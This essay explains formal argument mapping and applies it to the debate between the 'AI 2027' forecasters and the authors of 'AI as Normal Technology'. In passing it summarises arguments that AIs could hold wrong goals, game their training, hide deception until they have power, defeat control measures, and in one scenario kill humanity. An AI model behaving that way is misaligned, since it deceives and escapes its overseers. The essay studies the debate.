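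Experts on both sides have also answered many objections in advance. Yudkowsky has been arguing about AI risk for more than twenty years, and his book's website answers common objections. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essay addresses ways people misread it. Someone who has just thought of an objection may therefore face an answer that has gone through several drafts.

A fast, fluent answer to an objection mostly shows that the objection is common. It helps to look up how informed critics respond to that answer. The experts' own disagreement begins after the standard answer, so someone who gives up on hearing it misses that disagreement.

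### Several arguments for the same conclusion

Pollock's rule is that a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. A critic can therefore win an exchange completely and barely change the opponent's view.

As an illustration, suppose that someone starts with a credence of 20% in a claim, and then hears four independent arguments for it, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Their odds go from 1 to 4 up to 81 to 4, a credence of 95%. A critic now undercuts the arguments one at a time:

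| Arguments left | Odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 to 4 | 95% |
| 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The first refutation takes away only 8 percentage points and the third takes away 26, even though all the refutations are equally good. An opponent may therefore be right to change their mind only slightly after the first, but is wrong if they have still barely changed it after the third.

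This only works if the arguments are independent. MIRI's argument that superintelligence would have the wrong goals and Christiano's argument that training rewards AIs for gaming the grading both depend on today's training failing to produce the goals developers want. A reliable way to train the right goals would weaken both arguments, so they aren't two independent reasons for alarm.

An argument with several steps is different from several separate arguments, because refuting any one step defeats the whole argument. MIRI's case holds only if AI goes well past human level, pursues goals, has the wrong ones, and is able to win. If a reader gives each of these four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is only 41%. To judge how much a refutation matters, a reader needs to know whether the refuted claim was one of several separate supports for the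 conclusion or a step that everything else depended on.

### Mapping the replies

After more than two or three replies, it becomes hard to remember which arguments still stand. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung worked out a method for determining this. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) starts from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and formalizes it mathematically.

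An argumentation framework in Dung's sense consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. What the arguments say doesn't matter. The rest takes three definitions:

- A set of arguments S defends an argument A if, for every argument that attacks A, some member of S attacks that attacker. (Dung's own phrase is that A is acceptable with respect to S.)
- F(S) is the set of all the arguments that S defends.
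- The grounded extension is what you get if you start with the empty set, apply F, apply F again to the result, and continue until nothing changes. In a finite framework, this always works.

The grounded extension contains the arguments that a cautious person would accept. An argument that nothing attacks enters at the first step because it needs no defense.

**A chain of three.** B attacks A, and C attacks B.

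- F(∅) = {C}, because nothing attacks C.
- F({C}) = {A, C}, because the only attacker of A is B, and C attacks B.
- F({A, C}) = {A, C}. Nothing has changed, so we stop.

A and C stand, and B falls. The return of A to good standing after C defeats its attacker is what logicians call reinstatement.

**A chain of four.** Now add D, which attacks C.

- F(∅) = {D}.
- F({D}) = {B, D}, because D attacks C, the only attacker of B.
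- F({B, D}) = {B, D}, so we stop.

B and D stand, and A falls. Nobody has said anything new about A or B, but the verdict on both has reversed.

In a **loop**, A and B attack each other. Both have an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and we stop immediately. The cautious person accepts neither. Dung's example is about Richard Nixon, who was a Republican, which suggests he was not a pacifist, but also a Quaker, which suggests he was one.

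Dung also defines bolder sets, called preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments that don't attack each other and can answer every attack from outside. The Nixon loop has two, {A} and {B}. Someone could hold either position consistently and defend it against everything the other side says. Concerned and sceptical researchers could be in the same situation, each with an answer to every attack, while an onlooker who knows only the map has no reason to choose one side over the other.

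A new argument can break a loop. In another of Dung's examples, representatives of two warring countries argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first says that the two governments can't negotiate because the second's government doesn't recognise the first's. The second replies that the first's government doesn't recognise the second's either. These two arguments form a loop. Then the first says that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. This attacks the second's reply, and nothing attacks it, so the grounded extension now contains both of the first representative's arguments. The second representative would probably dispute the new argument.

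In a simple chain, the last unanswered argument decides everything. If the number of replies is even, the first argument stands, and if it is odd, the first argument falls. A reader who stops one reply early therefore gets exactly the opposite verdict. The short exchange about paperclips shows how easily this could happen:

- A: An AI that took its orders literally would seize the world's resources.
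- B: Such a system would fail at lesser tasks first, so nobody would give it power.
- C: A capable system might behave well until it had power.
- D: Developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to catch deception.
- E: A superintelligence would defeat such checks.

The original worry no longer holds after D, but it holds again after E. A sceptical writer could quote the exchange as far as D, and a concerned writer as far as E, without either misquoting anyone.

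Real exchanges are rarely this neat, but a reader can map most of them by hand:

1. Give each argument a letter and write down its main claim in one line.
2. Draw an arrow from each reply to the argument it attacks. Replies often change the subject and attack nothing, in which case they belong on the map as separate arguments.
3. If the reply undercuts, the arrow goes one way. If it only supports the opposite conclusion, draw an arrow back as well, because the two arguments rebut each other.
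4. Mark every argument that has no arrow pointing at it as standing. Cross out the arguments it attacks. Ignore what you have crossed out, and repeat until you get stuck. Anything left over is in a loop and needs more evidence.

An argument that faces two objections stands only if both fail, so one brilliant reply may not be enough to save it. People who compare a debate to a tennis match tend to miss that an objection raised twenty minutes ago still counts if nobody has answered it.

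### Do people restore a defended argument?

Dung's framework gives a defended argument the same status as one that nobody attacked. In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) tested whether people do the same. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and gave them short arguments to judge. One set began with the argument that Alex's car battery isn't working, so the car will halt. The attacking argument was that Alex changed the battery that day, so it is working. The defending argument was that the garage was closed, so Alex can't have changed it.

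Each participant judged six sets of this kind in three forms: the first argument alone, with its attacker, and with both attacker and defender. They rated the first argument's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average rating was 5.9 for the argument alone, 4.0 with the attacker, and 5.2 with both. Adding the defender therefore reversed only about two-thirds of the drop.

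The 4.0 is also informative, because 4 on this scale means "as false as true". The attacker only denied a premise, and people became undecided about the conclusion rather than deciding it was false.

Rahwan and colleagues suggest that seeing one objection makes people think of others. A simpler explanation may be that people still partly believe an attacker after seeing the defender. In the same study, 18 other people rated how strongly they believed the attackers, and the average fell only from 5.1 to 4.1 when a defender was present. Someone who still half believes that Alex changed the battery should be less sure than before that the car will halt.

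A second study, with 47 people, used a trickier pattern. The first argument was that Cody can't escape by flying because he doesn't fly. The second was that he does fly because he is a bird. Two more arguments defended the first, one that Cody isn't a bird because he is a rabbit, and the other that he isn't a bird because he is a cat. Because the defenders contradict each other, every argument has an attacker, so Dung's grounded extension is empty. Participants still restored the first argument about as much as they did with a single defender. They seem to have reasoned that Cody isn't a bird in either case, which is sensible if he must be a rabbit or a cat. Sceptics who reject an argument for incompatible reasons could likewise be right to reject it, although both reasons could be wrong.

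Twenty people is a very small sample, but the main result has held up. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the study online in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments* and analysed answers from 103 people. The average rating was 5.61 for an argument alone and 5.21 for the same argument after it was attacked and defended. In a second version, other participants saw all three arguments at once, which should have removed any shock from the attack, but they rated the conclusion 5.12 on average. In a third version, participants first read general rules that hinted at the coming objections. They gave higher ratings throughout, but still rated the defended argument lower than the argument alone.

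These results count against the idea that people rate the argument lower because an objection surprises them. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues don't think the results show that people follow a rule that fewer attackers is better, either, because participants always saw the arguments in the same order and some may have read the attacks as running both ways, treating the dead battery as evidence that Alex hadn't changed it. On that reading, Dung's cautious person would not accept the first argument at all. The researchers add that how people judge arguments doesn't settle how they should judge them, just as people being notoriously bad at probability isn't considered a flaw in probability theory.

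Rahwan and colleagues advise designers of persuasive software to avoid raising an objection, even if the software can answer it well, because the answer won't fully restore confidence in the argument. Human persuaders have the same incentive. In the AI dispute, a researcher who raises objections and answers them may therefore look less convincing than one who doesn't mention them.

### A graded version

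A defended argument deserves slightly less trust than one that nobody has attacked, because the defence could be mistaken. Logicians have developed several graded versions of Dung's framework, some of which use probabilities. The one below is about as simple as possible, and it is only an illustration because nobody knows how often replies about AI risk are sound.

We assume that the first argument is fine unless a reply defeats it. Each reply has a 0.6 probability of being sound, and a sound reply defeats its target unless a later reply defeats that sound reply first. With one reply, the first argument survives if the reply is unsound, which has a probability of 0.40. With two replies, the first argument falls only if the first reply is sound and the second isn't, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the first argument survives with a probability of 0.76. With each additional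 reply, the survival probability becomes 1 − (0.6 × the previous survival probability).

| Replies so far | Dung's verdict on the first argument | Probability that it stands | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stands | 1.00 | |
| 1 | falls | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| 2 | stands | 0.76 | +0.36 |
| 3 | falls | 0.54 | −0.22 |
| 4 | stands | 0.67 | +0.13 |
| 5 | falls | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| 6 | stands | 0.64 | +0.05 |

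Dung's verdict flips every time, but each change in the probability is 0.6 times the size of the one before, so the probability settles at 1/1.6, or 0.625. If every reply were certain to be sound, the changes would never shrink, and the probability would keep flipping as Dung's verdict does.

The figure of 0.625 is higher than one half only because the model treats the first argument as sound unless a reply defeats it. If the first argument also has only a 0.6 chance of being sound, the final figure is 0.375. Neither number is the probability that the argument's conclusion is true, since a conclusion can be true even if one argument for it fails.

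The calculation also assumes that the replies are independent, so that whether one is sound has no bearing on whether the others are. In a real dispute, one side's replies often rest on a shared premise. In the extreme case, all the critic's replies are sound or unsound together, with a 0.6 probability of being sound, and the same is true of the defender's. The first argument then has a 0.40 probability of standing after one reply and 0.76 after two, as before. But the probability returns to 0.40 after three replies and 0.76 after four, and it keeps alternating because each side's later replies depend on the same premise as its first. People who feel that they have been going round in circles may be in an exchange like this. Examining the premise that one side keeps relying on would help them more than counting replies.

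### When to keep reading

If the illustration is roughly right, readers are furthest off if they stop after the first reply. They would rate the argument at 0.40, while someone who read the whole exchange would rate it at about 0.63. Reading three replies brings the rating within 0.09 of the final figure, and the seventh reply changes it by less than 0.03.

The better the replies are, the longer it takes to settle whether the first argument stands. If each reply has a 0.9 chance of being sound, the probability that the first argument stands goes from 1 to 0.10 after one reply, then to 0.91, 0.18 and 0.84, and it takes 29 replies before a new one changes it by less than 0.05. If the chance is only 0.3, the third reply already changes it by less than 0.03. So a reader can safely stop early when both sides argue poorly, but can be misled by stopping halfway through an exchange between strong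 opponents.

A reader usually learns more from checking one early reply carefully than from reading several late ones. Suppose she has followed a long chain and puts the first argument at 0.625. If she investigates the first reply and finds it unsound, the argument stands and she can ignore everything that came after. If she finds it sound, the figure falls to 0.375. In the paperclip exchange, she would check whether organisations test a system on lesser tasks before they trust it with greater ones. She can make some progress on that question without knowing anything about superintelligence, because it is about how businesses and governments behave.

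The value of following another reply also depends on how much the conclusion rests on the argument in dispute. In the earlier example of four independent arguments, losing one lowered the credence by 8 points. A fourth reply about that argument would change its standing by 0.13, and so change the credence by only about 1 point. The reader would learn more from an argument she hasn't examined yet. But in an argument like MIRI's, every step has to hold, so a single well-supported reply to one step could defeat it.

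Finally, a reply deserves attention if it adds a new fact, experiment or premise, especially if it includes a prediction that people can check, but not if it only restates an earlier reply with more conviction.

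## One exchange from start to finish: "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

The exchange between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* is a good one to map because both teams wrote at length, argued in good faith, and made some predictions that have since been tested. The main replies appeared between April and November 2025.

### April 2025: two forecasts

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. They wrote a month-by-month scenario, with numbers wherever they could supply them, in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and build smarter and smarter successors. The scenario has two endings. In the worse one, the AIs kill everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline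 for its possible destruction of humanity*.

The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for this to happen, but the most likely year can still have a low probability. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of it happening, were later. Many readers took 2027 to be the date by which the authors thought it would probably happen, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to correct the misunderstanding.

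Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay happened to appear less than two weeks later, on 15 April. They said they were describing the median outcome, though they gave no probabilities, whereas "AI 2027" described the year its team thought most likely. The two essays could therefore have differed even if the teams had agreed on every probability. But the teams did disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI would take decades to transform the world even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

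### Summer 2025: Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander wrote the reply for the *AI 2027* team, which appeared as the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He attacked six theses:

1. **Advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.** Alexander replied that millions of people already use AI, often against company policy.
2. **AI progress has strict speed limits.** Narayanan and Kapoor's example was the self-driving car, which took over two decades because developers had to test it carefully on real roads. Alexander pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. He concluded that today's AI is slow because it needs so much data, and that future AI may need less.
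3. **Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.** Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale. Alexander replied that the same is true of size, yet a jumbo jet is larger than a person.
4. **People can control AI without aligning it.** Alexander agreed that control helps while AI is close to human level. He thought that relying on it against a superintelligence would be like relying on web encryption against the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service.
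5. **Policymakers can put "speculative" risks to one side.** Alexander replied that estimates of ordinary risks are shaky too. On the forecasting website Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and a quarter put it above 40%. A global COVID pandemic also looked speculative to many people in early 2020.
6. **We need not prepare for distant risks.** Alexander replied that climate change and housing shortages would be easier to deal with if people had started decades ago.

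Narayanan and Kapoor did not quite assert the fifth thesis. Alexander admitted that they "make no explicit recommendations" there and that he was interpreting them. They do want governments to prepare for catastrophes, by building a general ability to cope with surprises. So even if Alexander is right that the category of speculative risk is confused, they could keep most of their policy advice. Elsewhere he quoted them at length, and he called them "75% allies and only 25% opponents".

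### September 2025: a reply that "mostly talks past us"

Narayanan and Kapoor thanked Alexander in their guide but declined to answer him point by point. They felt that his response "mostly talks past us" and that they would probably talk past him in turn. They had held eight to ten moderated conversations in the previous year and preferred these because both sides could ask stupid questions and edit the result before anyone else saw it.

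They also thought he had the wrong cruxes. Alexander's biggest disagreement with them was about whether AI would soon start improving itself recursively. Narayanan and Kapoor said this was not a crux for them, because bottlenecks outside the lab would keep recursive self-improvement from producing superintelligence. But in a footnote they wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong" if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This makes it at least partly a crux for them, because learning that it had happened would make them doubt their thesis more.

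Narayanan and Kapoor gave forecasting as an example of the two sides talking past each other. In April 2025 they had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Alexander answered that humans evolved on the savanna, where nothing rewarded getting the best possible score in a forecasting contest. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that they had explicitly rejected this biological idea of human ability and meant what people can do with training and tools, including AI.

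Alexander also made a better argument. He said that forecasters have kept improving for forty years, through better methods and ways of combining their opinions, and that at each stage someone could have mistaken the current best for the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that better data and training help humans as well as AI, and that, unlike in chess, massive computation gives no decisive advantage in forecasting. These are proper answers, so they engaged with him more than they had promised to.

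They did not answer his argument that AI could learn from less data, or his comparison with nuclear war. They restated their belief in control without explaining how it would work on an AI far cleverer than the people in charge. A map of the exchange should mark these arguments as unanswered, which does not mean they are right.

### November 2025: the joint article

Both teams had meanwhile been working on a statement of what they agreed on. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought them together and wrote the first draft of *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen signed for *AI 2027*. The article has eleven points of agreement, and much of it depends on the term "strong AGI" (strong artificial general intelligence). It defines this as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least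 as well as top humans, and so can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

They agreed on these points, among others:

- Until strong AGI arrives, AI is a normal technology. When AI automates one part of AI research, some other part becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up "but not dramatically so".
- If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, things will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor said that in such a world their view would have failed or stopped being useful.
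- AI could beat the best humans on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, by 2027 or 2028. Yet at the end of 2029 it might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably.
- Alignment is unsolved, and AI must not control critical systems.
- If AI improved very rapidly in secret, the result would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen also gave their median dates for strong AGI. Since publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo had moved his from 2028 to 2030, Lifland from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen from 2031 to 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, but expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

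The article grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at CSET, a think tank in Washington. Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near future there, and were surprised that they couldn't. Their predictions for the next few years mostly overlapped, even though their views of the long run were wildly different.

So a few years of steady progress would be weak evidence of which team is right, since both expected it. Early, rapid acceleration would be more informative. Kokotajlo thought strong AGI was about as likely as not by 2030, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought it could not be developed in a lab at all, because it would require a long feedback loop with the real world.

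### Two chains of replies

The table below sets out the dispute about how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor made the argument in row C in April 2025, and Alexander answered it that summer. Narayanan and Kapoor returned to it with new figures in September.

| | Who | Argument | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Narayanan and Kapoor | In high-stakes work, AI spreads decades after its invention, because people are careful. | B, E |
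| B | Alexander | The boldest users set the pace. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. | C |
| C | Narayanan and Kapoor | Many people use AI, but not much. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, for at most 3.5% of work hours. | D |
| D | Alexander | Hours are the wrong measure. An official could get a country's tariff policy from AI in one session. | nobody |
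| E | Alexander | The users who matter most are AI labs, governments and the military, and nothing stops the labs from using AI at once. | nobody directly |

Alexander mostly measured adoption by how many people use AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to know how long people use it and what for. They reported that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. They also cited a survey in which only 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. That figure is hard to reconcile with Alexander's 76%, and neither side tried to do so. A reader could make progress just by looking up what each survey asked.

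If we simply follow the arrows, the claim that AI spreads slowly is defeated, because Alexander had the last word twice. His tariff argument is weak, though, because it relied on a rumour, which the government denied, that AI had suggested President Trump's tariffs. His point about the labs is much better. It undercuts the inference from slow adoption in hospitals to slow effects overall, although it does not show that hospitals adopt AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's nearest answer was their general claim about bottlenecks outside the lab, and they had left military AI out of their essay.

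The other table shows the dispute about what happens when AI automates AI research.

| | Who | Argument | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Once AI automates AI research, progress accelerates until it produces superintelligence. | G, I |
| G | Narayanan and Kapoor | Automation will increase gradually, and AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. | H |
| H | Alexander | Gradual does not mean slow. Exponential growth has no sudden jumps either. | nobody |
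| I | Narayanan and Kapoor | Better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the lab, such as the need for real-world data. | J |
| J | Alexander | AI could come to need less data, and a superintelligence could get officials to cut red tape. | nobody |

This time the ambiguous word is "gradual". Narayanan and Kapoor used it for a process that leaves people time to adapt, while Alexander used it for any process without a sudden jump. He compared his own team's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. He could therefore agree that automation would be gradual and still expect it to be complete in a year or two.

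Alexander's remark about red tape only helps persuade someone who already thinks the labs will reach superintelligence, which the bottlenecks were supposed to prevent. His point about data doesn't depend on that assumption and deserved an answer, which a reader gave in a comment under the AI Futures Project post. The reader, who had taught people to ride motorcycles, suggested that learners reuse abilities their bodies already have. If so, teenagers who learn to drive quickly are not learning from very little data. The comment undercuts Alexander's example, though AI could still become more efficient at learning from data.

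The joint article did not settle the matter. Its authors recorded that one team expected an intelligence explosion and the other expected bottlenecks.

### Can AI out-forecast people?

Alexander returned to the forecasting prediction in July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He had just been to a conference on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. One founder said his own AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believed him, but noted that the best human forecasters can probably beat the markets too, and that AI has the advantage of being able to bet on hundreds of markets a week.

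The scores on Metaculus are more useful, because the site gives people and AI the same questions. As of May 2026, ordinary chatbots were close to the combined forecast of all the site's users but far behind its professional forecasters. Alexander allowed for the extra software that startups build around these models to make them research a question properly, and estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 in July, against 36 for the professionals. AI had been gaining 0.9 points a month, and at that rate it would catch up in about six months. In the site's spring tournament, people took the top two places and an AI came third. Alexander's best guess was that AI was very slightly better in finance and people were very slightly better at everything else.

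Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts), was less impressed. Its *Not So Fast* objected to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that several AI models were now "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters". The institute had compared new models with superforecasters' scores from July 2024, when they had worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which do better than individuals. Many of the questions could be settled by looking at a sports or climate database. The AI may also have been copying market prices, since the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

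Good Judgment preferred a test by the *Financial Times* on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI only matched the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's dipped below 90%.

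The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its points about teamwork and copying are good, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams. Its complaint about old scores does not apply to Metaculus, where the human forecasters are current. The prediction was holding up on the evidence up to the summer of 2026. AI would have to clearly outperform trained people to refute it, because a tie is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that trained people are already close to the best possible performance.

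Alexander agreed that this is a great test case. He usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but said he had thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. For the test to work, everyone would need to agree beforehand on which tools the human forecasters may use, because a team that can consult the best AI forecaster is unlikely to do much worse than it.

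### Can AI discover new science?

In their joint article, everyone on both sides expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs, and that AIs would "not be able to independently discover new science". The prediction about jobs still looks plausible, but within a year the one about science had begun to look doubtful.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of exactly how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers has to grow with their size. Many researchers had expected a different answer, according to Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Earlier that month, a startup's research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the system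 found the proof on the third day of a run. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, also came out in November.

There are two ways to defend the expectation. One is that the AIs were not independent, since people chose the problems and sometimes improved the results. For example, Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened an Anthropic model's proof for their October paper on two well-known problems about the limits of fast algorithms. The other is that mathematics is not science, since a computer can check a proof without running an experiment or waiting for a patient to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor had always said that AI improves fastest where it can practise without real-world constraints.

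The second defence has some merit, because AI may well be slower to make discoveries that need a laboratory. But the authors did not make an exception for mathematics. If someone had asked them in 2025 whether an AI that solved a famous open problem in three days would count, they would probably have said yes. If so, they were wrong by more than two years.

Both teams got this wrong, even though agreement between rivals ought to be more reliable than agreement between friends. The statement that they "all expect" something doesn't show how strongly each team expected it. The *AI 2027* team wrote that they agreed with this picture of early 2029 "only barely", whereas Narayanan and Kapoor agreed because they did not expect strong AGI any time soon. The two teams had also seen the same AI systems in 2025, so the same evidence could mislead them both.

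### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the best evidence on this question on 5 November 2026. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

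- The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times.
- When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4.
- METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought that other causes had mattered in late 2025.

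Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The evidence that a speed-up exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

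The result favours the *AI 2027* team. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that if METR is right, AI is accelerating AI progress five months ahead of their scenario. The result also weakens a claim in the two teams' joint article, which said that partial automation would not speed up research dramatically. Some people might not call a doubling dramatic, but METR did not find a bottleneck, which counts against the expectation that one would appear quickly.

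In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published their own evidence in an essay called "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". It was based on two case studies, one of them the test in which expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This does not contradict METR's result, because Narayanan and Kapoor tested whether AI can carry out a research project by itself, while METR measured how much faster a company full of human researchers works with AI's help. People call both "automated research", so someone could easily quote either result as a refutation of the other.

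Bottlenecks also remain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If writing code were all it took to improve a model, METR should have found much more than a doubling. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods, but it suggests that something else still limits progress.

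METR also did not test what Narayanan and Kapoor regard as the main issue. They could accept that a lab has doubled its pace and still hold that hospitals, courts and factories will take decades to change. But the claim in their 2025 guide that AI researchers are "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement is now harder to defend. METR found that AI makes a large contribution to the work of designing its successor, though it did not find that AI can do this work without people.

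In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What both teams did next

The *AI 2027* team has changed its dates repeatedly, in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 until early 2025, then 2028, and by August 2025 the end of 2029, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Around the turn of the year he said things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the team found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace it had predicted.

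That average made the scenario look more accurate than it was. A writer at Second Thoughts pointed out that it mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's boost to programmers' productivity was only 17% of what the team had predicted, while the leading labs' revenue was 80% of the prediction. The team replied in an AI Futures Project comment that they had overestimated the boost in early 2025 because METR had not yet published a study of programmers, and that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

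Then the dates started to move closer again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in April that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder has arrived when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. After METR's assessment, the whole team forecast that one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

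These reversals are partly to the team's credit, because the team published numbers, graded them, and changed its mind when the evidence changed. But a forecast that moves by two years and back in eighteen months cannot have been very precise at any point, including in its latest version. Narayanan and Kapoor look steadier, partly because they have given no dates to revise. Their 2026 essays apply the same framework to law and software, and in one they argue that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't.

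That makes it all the more useful to have measurements that both teams accept in advance. At the end of their joint article, the teams wrote that they were working together on metrics to show which future was coming, and told readers to "stay tuned". No joint set of metrics appears in Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, which runs to August 2026, or in the *AI 2027* team's list of posts, which runs to early October. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the *AI 2027* team's own methods for forecasting when AI will automate coding, which are based on programmers' productivity and on revenue.

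CRUX, which Narayanan and others introduced in April 2026 in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, is the closest thing to the promised metrics. Its 17 researchers give AI long, messy real-world tasks because models are starting to reach the top scores on the usual benchmarks. CRUX can show what AI is able to do, but neither team has said in advance which results would make it give up its view.

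## Looking for the point that would change minds: the experiments

Other people have searched for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds. Some did this through years of private conversation, and others were paid to do it in experiments.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method for two people who disagree. Sabien (2017), in *Double crux*, describes it as a search for a second statement that is crucial to both people's beliefs and that they also disagree about. The method has five steps:

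1. Find a disagreement.
2. Make it concrete, by agreeing on what the words mean and what would count as being right.
3. Look for a double crux. Each person lists what would change their own mind, and they compare the lists.
4. Check it. Each person imagines learning the answer and asks whether they really would change their mind.
5. Repeat the process with the new question, until they reach something they can look up or test.

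Suppose two managers disagree about whether an AI agent should run their company's payroll. They specify that the agent would start in January and that nobody would approve individual payments. One is in favour because she thinks the agent would make fewer mistakes than the clerks, and the other is against because he thinks it would make more. The error rate seems to be a double crux, and they could test it on last year's records. But when he imagines the agent making no mistakes, he realises he would still be against it because the clerks would lose their jobs. The error rate was never his crux, so testing it would not have ended the disagreement.

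CFAR reports that even "fumbling and inexpert" attempts at double crux seem to help. This is the impression of people who teach the method, and Sabien calls the account preliminary in the CFAR handbook version of *Double Crux*.

### Soares, Christiano and a hundred hours

Nate Soares spent years trying to reach agreement with researchers who did not share MIRI's views. In 2023 he estimated very roughly that he had spent 100 hours (possibly 50 or 200) with Paul Christiano. He put the figure at about 40 hours with Daniel Dewey, 30 with Nick Beckstead, 20 with Holden Karnofsky and 15 with Tom Davidson, all of whom worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. They tried plain argument, conversations with a facilitator, slow written exchanges and live written debates, but none of these formats noticeably sped up progress toward agreement.

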